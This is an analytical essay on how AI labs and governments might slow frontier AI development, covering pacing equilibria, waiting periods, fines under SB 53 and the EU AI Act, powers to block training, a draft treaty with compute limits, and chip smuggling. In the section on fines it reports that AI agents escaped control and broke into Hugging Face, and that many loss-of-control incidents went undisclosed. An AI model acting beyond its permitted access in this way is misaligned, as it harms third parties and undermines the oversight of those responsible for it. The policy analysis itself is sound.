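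### Can firms pace each other?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government involvement. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 to 1, and it can resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a constant speed g < 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached. As in their earlier model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and r is the discount rate.

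In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, when the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance exactly as fast as safety research does. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up.

Suppose the hazard above the safety level is constant at λ. For two firms that start at that level, the values of pacing and racing, as multiples of current profit, are

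P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing makes profits grow faster but adds the hazard. Pacing can last only if P is at least R, which requires λ to be at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing remains an equilibrium as long as λ is at most (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. Between these limits both equilibria exist, as in a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

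These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. Real labs have internal models that outsiders don't know about, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress becomes visible only after a lag, when they deploy their models. A firm that breaks the pacing agreement can race unnoticed for the length of the lag. Once its rival sees this, the rival responds by racing forever, but the violator already has a lasting lead.

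The table uses their formulas with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5. Time is in years.

| Hazard above the safety level | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 5.71 | none |
| 0.13 | 5.56 | 5.71 | 12 weeks |
| 0.15 | 5.00 | 5.71 | 1.2 years |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 5.71 | 4.5 years |
| 0.30 | 2.86 | 5.71 | any |

In the third row, breaking the agreement is worth 5.60 with a one-year lag and 6.68 with a three-year lag. A calculating firm would therefore keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second. In the last row, the danger alone would keep a firm from running ahead, even if nobody is watching.

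Faster detection always helps in this model because a firm can start racing again if its rival breaks the agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection could break an agreement to stop on a shared date, because stopping was permanent and a firm that broke the agreement had no retaliation to fear.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this the first of three steps and calls it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that evaluators have begun work there.

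Evaluators would help most with a calculating violator, which they could expose early, and with a disordered organisation, whose leaders might learn from them that a team had ignored the agreed pace. They would help less with a firm that believes the hazard is 0.10 when it is 0.15, because it would race openly until someone convinced it of the danger. A firm that accepts ruin for a chance of winning would race at any hazard in the table.

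Both firms in the model care about profit and know the true hazard, so neither is the type that never stops. If one were, its rival's restraint would achieve nothing, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm.

### What does a waiting period cost those who keep it?

Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

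In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Both are far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

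A company that ignores the rule also gains roughly the length of the delay. Suppose the leading labs wait 60 days each time and reach superintelligence 126 days later than they otherwise would. A lab 93 days behind them, which was the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in December 2026, could ignore the rule and get there 33 days before them. The comparison is rough, since a lab that far behind may lack the chips to keep up. With a 14-day wait, the leaders would still be 56 days ahead, so they could adopt it alone at less risk. A longer wait requires either a law that also binds the lab behind them or a larger lead.

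### Fines that a large company can afford

Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing about safety. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

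| Law or proposal | Who it covers | Strongest penalty or power |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | strictest duties for developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | similar developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | strictest duties for general-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and removal from the EU market |
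| Amodei's outline | developers of frontier models | a block on release, internal use or training |

The smallest company that SB 53's fines cover has $500 million in annual revenue and takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. It would take in enough to cover a European fine of 3% of turnover in 11 days. If releasing a model a month early would bring in $40 million, a calculating company would do it even if it were sure to be fined $1 million. The European fine could deter it, but only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeded the gain. The European Commission has only been able to impose these fines since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

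*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure may correct a misinformed company's beliefs about its rivals, and it makes a broken promise easier to prove, but it gives a company that wants to win whatever the consequences no reason to stop.

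Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A likely reason is that the law's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, *California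 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be at least $265,000. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger total. The state is also asking for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for binding orders on its future conduct, and these requests probably matter more to the company than the fines.

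### The power to stop a training run

Amodei's outline would go further than a fine. It would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also impose the speed limit, controlling how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have given the government only the power to block or deter deployment.

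Blocking a release comes too late if the danger arises inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A regulator can avoid this problem by stopping the training run, but only if it knows about the run.

A government can enforce such an order on any of the five kinds of actor within its own borders. If a company ignores the order, police can enter its data centre or the grid operator can cut off its electricity. But an American regulator has no such authority over a lab in another country, and a government determined to win the race won't use the authority it has.

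Deciding when to use the power would also be hard. Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that the government could avoid contested judgements, since these risks are so hard to measure. But Lifland still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public interest against their own. A calculating company could use the dispute over evidence to delay an order until the training run had finished. Putting the burden of proof on the company before training begins would prevent this but would also delay harmless projects.

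The outline isn't law, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have promised legislation, but one political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it.

Amodei would keep existing liability law alongside new regulation, so that a careless company still has to pay for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible disaster gets worse.

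### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A weak rule can do harm even if everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both invest in safety and performance and share the revenue. If a rule requires only the finished product to meet a minimum safety level, the developer can leave the safety work to the specialist.

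In a simple numerical example of this, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety | Safety if the specialist unexpectedly ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
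| product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| developer must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The weak rule in the second row reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4, so the developer saves its money and ends up slightly better off. The stronger rules in the third row double safety and raise both companies' profits, because each can invest without worrying that the other will take advantage of it.

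In the model by Laufer and colleagues, companies always meet the standard or leave the market, so the last column goes beyond their analysis. A violation does the most damage under the weak rule, because the developer has already cut its own work, expecting the specialist to comply. Safety then falls to half of what it would have been with no rule. A requirement on the developer limits the damage, because the developer's contribution remains when the specialist cheats.

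This supports aiming SB 53 and similar laws at the companies that build frontier models. However, SB 53 lets each company write its own plan, so it sets no common minimum that other companies could rely on.

### Would pacing protect the leading firms?

Critics of pacing worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A leading lab can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation. It is hard to judge a company's motives from its position on a law, and that position can change quickly. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or it may have wanted its competitors to bear the same costs.

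It helps to ask whom each rule would restrain. A fixed fee for audits burdens small companies most. A waiting period for models that exceed the current frontier restrains the leader most, so a leader that only wants protection from competitors has little reason to choose it. Lawmakers could exempt companies whose models are well below the frontier. That would address the newcomers' main complaint, although a laggard could use the exemption to catch up.

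American antitrust law creates a different problem, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to slow down would do that. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law that imposes the same limit on every company avoids this problem because no company has to make a deal with its rivals. It also applies to companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

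### A treaty with a limit on training

No national law can reach a lab in another country. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft of an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips at a registered site where inspectors could check their use. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, since better methods could make a small, hidden set of chips dangerous. Inspectors could visit at short notice to follow up suspicions, and governments would protect whistleblowers and share intelligence.

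The coalition would keep AI chips from countries that refused to join, unless they accepted monitoring. If a state or group inside or outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with measures ranging from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware.

The draft agreement can therefore rely on incentives with only some governments. A calculating government should comply if it expects inspectors to catch it early. A misinformed one may comply once inspections show that its rivals have stopped. Against a violator that accepts ruin or never stops, the agreement relies on the same kind of force as MAIM, with the same danger of war if the violator has nuclear weapons. It does offer better evidence of a violation than MAIM, because hiding chips from inspectors is clearly forbidden.

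### How visible is a secret project?

The figures below compare the limits with what hidden chips could do. They assume that an H100 completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A run of 10²⁷ operations is ten times SB 53's threshold.

| Hidden chips | Power | Time to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 5,000 years |
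| 1,400 | 2 megawatts | 3 weeks | 57 years |
| 140,000 | 200 megawatts | 5 hours | 7 months |

A project with 1,400 chips could break the limit in three weeks while using no more electricity than an ordinary factory, so inspectors might well miss it. But the limit is far below the scale of today's largest models, so this violation wouldn't bring the project close to superintelligence unless its researchers had found much better methods. A project with 140,000 chips would be far more dangerous but also far easier to notice.

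Published estimates of how long a government could hide such a project rest on very different assumptions. The treaty plan in *AI 2040* assumes that anyone would need ten years to assemble enough untraceable computing power. Past secret programmes stayed hidden for very different lengths of time. An Iranian opposition group exposed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began, while the Soviet biological weapons programme remained largely hidden for 17 years. A large data centre is more like Natanz because it needs a conspicuous building and imported equipment.

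Several imperfect methods can be effective together. If satellite images, purchase records and informants each had an independent 25% chance of exposing a project each year, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 58% within one year and 82% within two. The true figures would be lower, because a government that was good at hiding from one method would probably be good at hiding from the others. If a project needed only seven months, the chance of exposing it before it finished would be lower still.

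The first inventory of chips is therefore crucial, because inspectors can more easily miss chips that disappeared before the agreement began than chips they have already counted.

### How many chips have already disappeared?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls limit what China can build and, unlike a treaty, don't need its consent.

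In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers' records aren't public. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that is roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at that rate. This is compatible with the median, though the newspaper's figure is a minimum and covers a different period.

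Prosecutors have caught only part of this trade. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and misdescribed the goods on shipping papers. At $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

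Most smugglers are presumably calculating violators, so better enforcement should reduce smuggling. The controls can also work without stopping all of it. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, estimated that the Chinese company Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If both figures are about right, smuggling adds a lot to China's supply, but much less than unrestricted trade would.

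Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries or copy a leading model's abilities by training on its answers. Amodei would block remote access to data centres, crack down on such copying, protect model weights and restrict chipmaking equipment. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Export controls last only as long as the country imposing them wants to keep them. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved customers in China in return for a 25% share of the revenue. A determined rival may wait for such a change, or build its own chip industry in the meantime.

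The controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls will remain whatever China does, they give it no reason to cooperate, as happened with the sanctions on Iraq. The United States could instead offer chips for use at monitored sites, where inspectors could check that China kept its promise. That would give the United States more influence if China responds to incentives, but less protection if China will keep racing regardless.

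### Which proposal holds against which actor?

The table rates these proposals and MAIM by how well they would restrain each kind of actor.

| Proposal | Calculating violator | Misinformed violator | Violator with unusual aims | Disordered organisation | Never-stopping type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual pacing | holds if hidden progress soon becomes visible | fails until evidence changes its beliefs | fails if it accepts ruin | weakens, though evaluators can alert its leaders | fails |
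| Disclosure laws with fines | weakens, because many fines are small | weakens, though disclosure may correct it | fails | weakens, though reports may reach its leaders | fails |
| Power to block training | holds at home | holds at home | holds at home | holds at home | holds at home |
| International halt with inspections | holds if detection is early | holds if inspections correct its beliefs | weakens, and may require force | weakens, because orders may not reach every lab | weakens, because only force remains |
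| Chip export controls | weakens, because smuggling pays | weakens | weakens | weakens | weakens |
| MAIM | holds under narrow conditions | fails as a threat | fails as a threat | fails as a threat | fails as a threat |

In the export controls row, "weakens" means that the controls delay every actor but don't reliably stop any of them. Sabotage under MAIM could also delay the four actors that ignore the threat of sabotage. The power to block training has the best results in the table, but only because its row leaves out foreign rivals and assumes a government that is willing to act and able to detect the training run.

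Some of these measures make up for each other's weaknesses. A country that can stop its own labs can make more believable promises to other countries. Export controls reduce the number of untracked chips that inspectors have to find. Mutual pacing requires no new law, so companies could begin it while governments negotiate, as far as antitrust law allows.

### The danger of assuming the worst

A government that wrongly assumes a rival will never stop racing may destroy an agreement that would have worked. The failures in the last column can seem to justify racing because an agreement with a rival that never stops restrains only those who keep it.

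Suppose that a working agreement is worth 10 to the frontrunner and a race is worth 2. If the frontrunner pauses and offers an agreement, but the rival races anyway, the frontrunner loses an additional c by having waited. If q is the chance that the rival will never stop, and any other rival would accept, the offer is worth making when

q < 8 / (8 + c)

If a failed offer costs 2, the frontrunner should make it unless it is more than 80% sure that the rival is a never-stopping type. If a failed offer costs 72, perhaps because the rival would gain permanent dominance, a 10% chance that the rival is that type is enough to rule out the offer. The case for racing therefore depends as much on the cost of a failed pause as on how likely the rival is to be a never-stopping type. Good inspections reduce that cost because the frontrunner finds out sooner that it has to resume.

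Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about this. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He prefers to slow down only as much as the American lead allows. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years, far longer than that lead. He would pause development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then he would go as slowly as possible without losing.

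Lifland's order has the advantage of producing evidence about whether a rival would stop. While the frontrunner races, a rival that would stop and one that never would both keep racing, so the frontrunner can't tell them apart. Offering an agreement can distinguish them, although a refusal is ambiguous because Chinese leaders might reject a fair agreement if they didn't believe the United States would keep its side. But if Amodei is right that the risks are manageable within the lead, a pause would use up part of that lead to get information that the United States may not need.

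The same mistake can destroy an agreement after it has begun. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm following the pacing strategy races forever once it sees the other break the agreement. This works in the model because firms never misread what they see. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, two honest firms following this strategy would have a 40% chance of ending up in a permanent race within ten years. A limited response that let firms return to pacing after a second inspection would avoid most of these failures. It would also deter violations less, so it would still have to take away whatever lead the violator gained.

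Governments could test a rival's intentions before risking much. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires so little of either country that using it would prove little about whether they would comply with a halt in AI development. A harder test would be for each country to open one large data centre to the other's inspectors. The inspections would expose some secrets, but neither country would have to slow down while waiting for the result.
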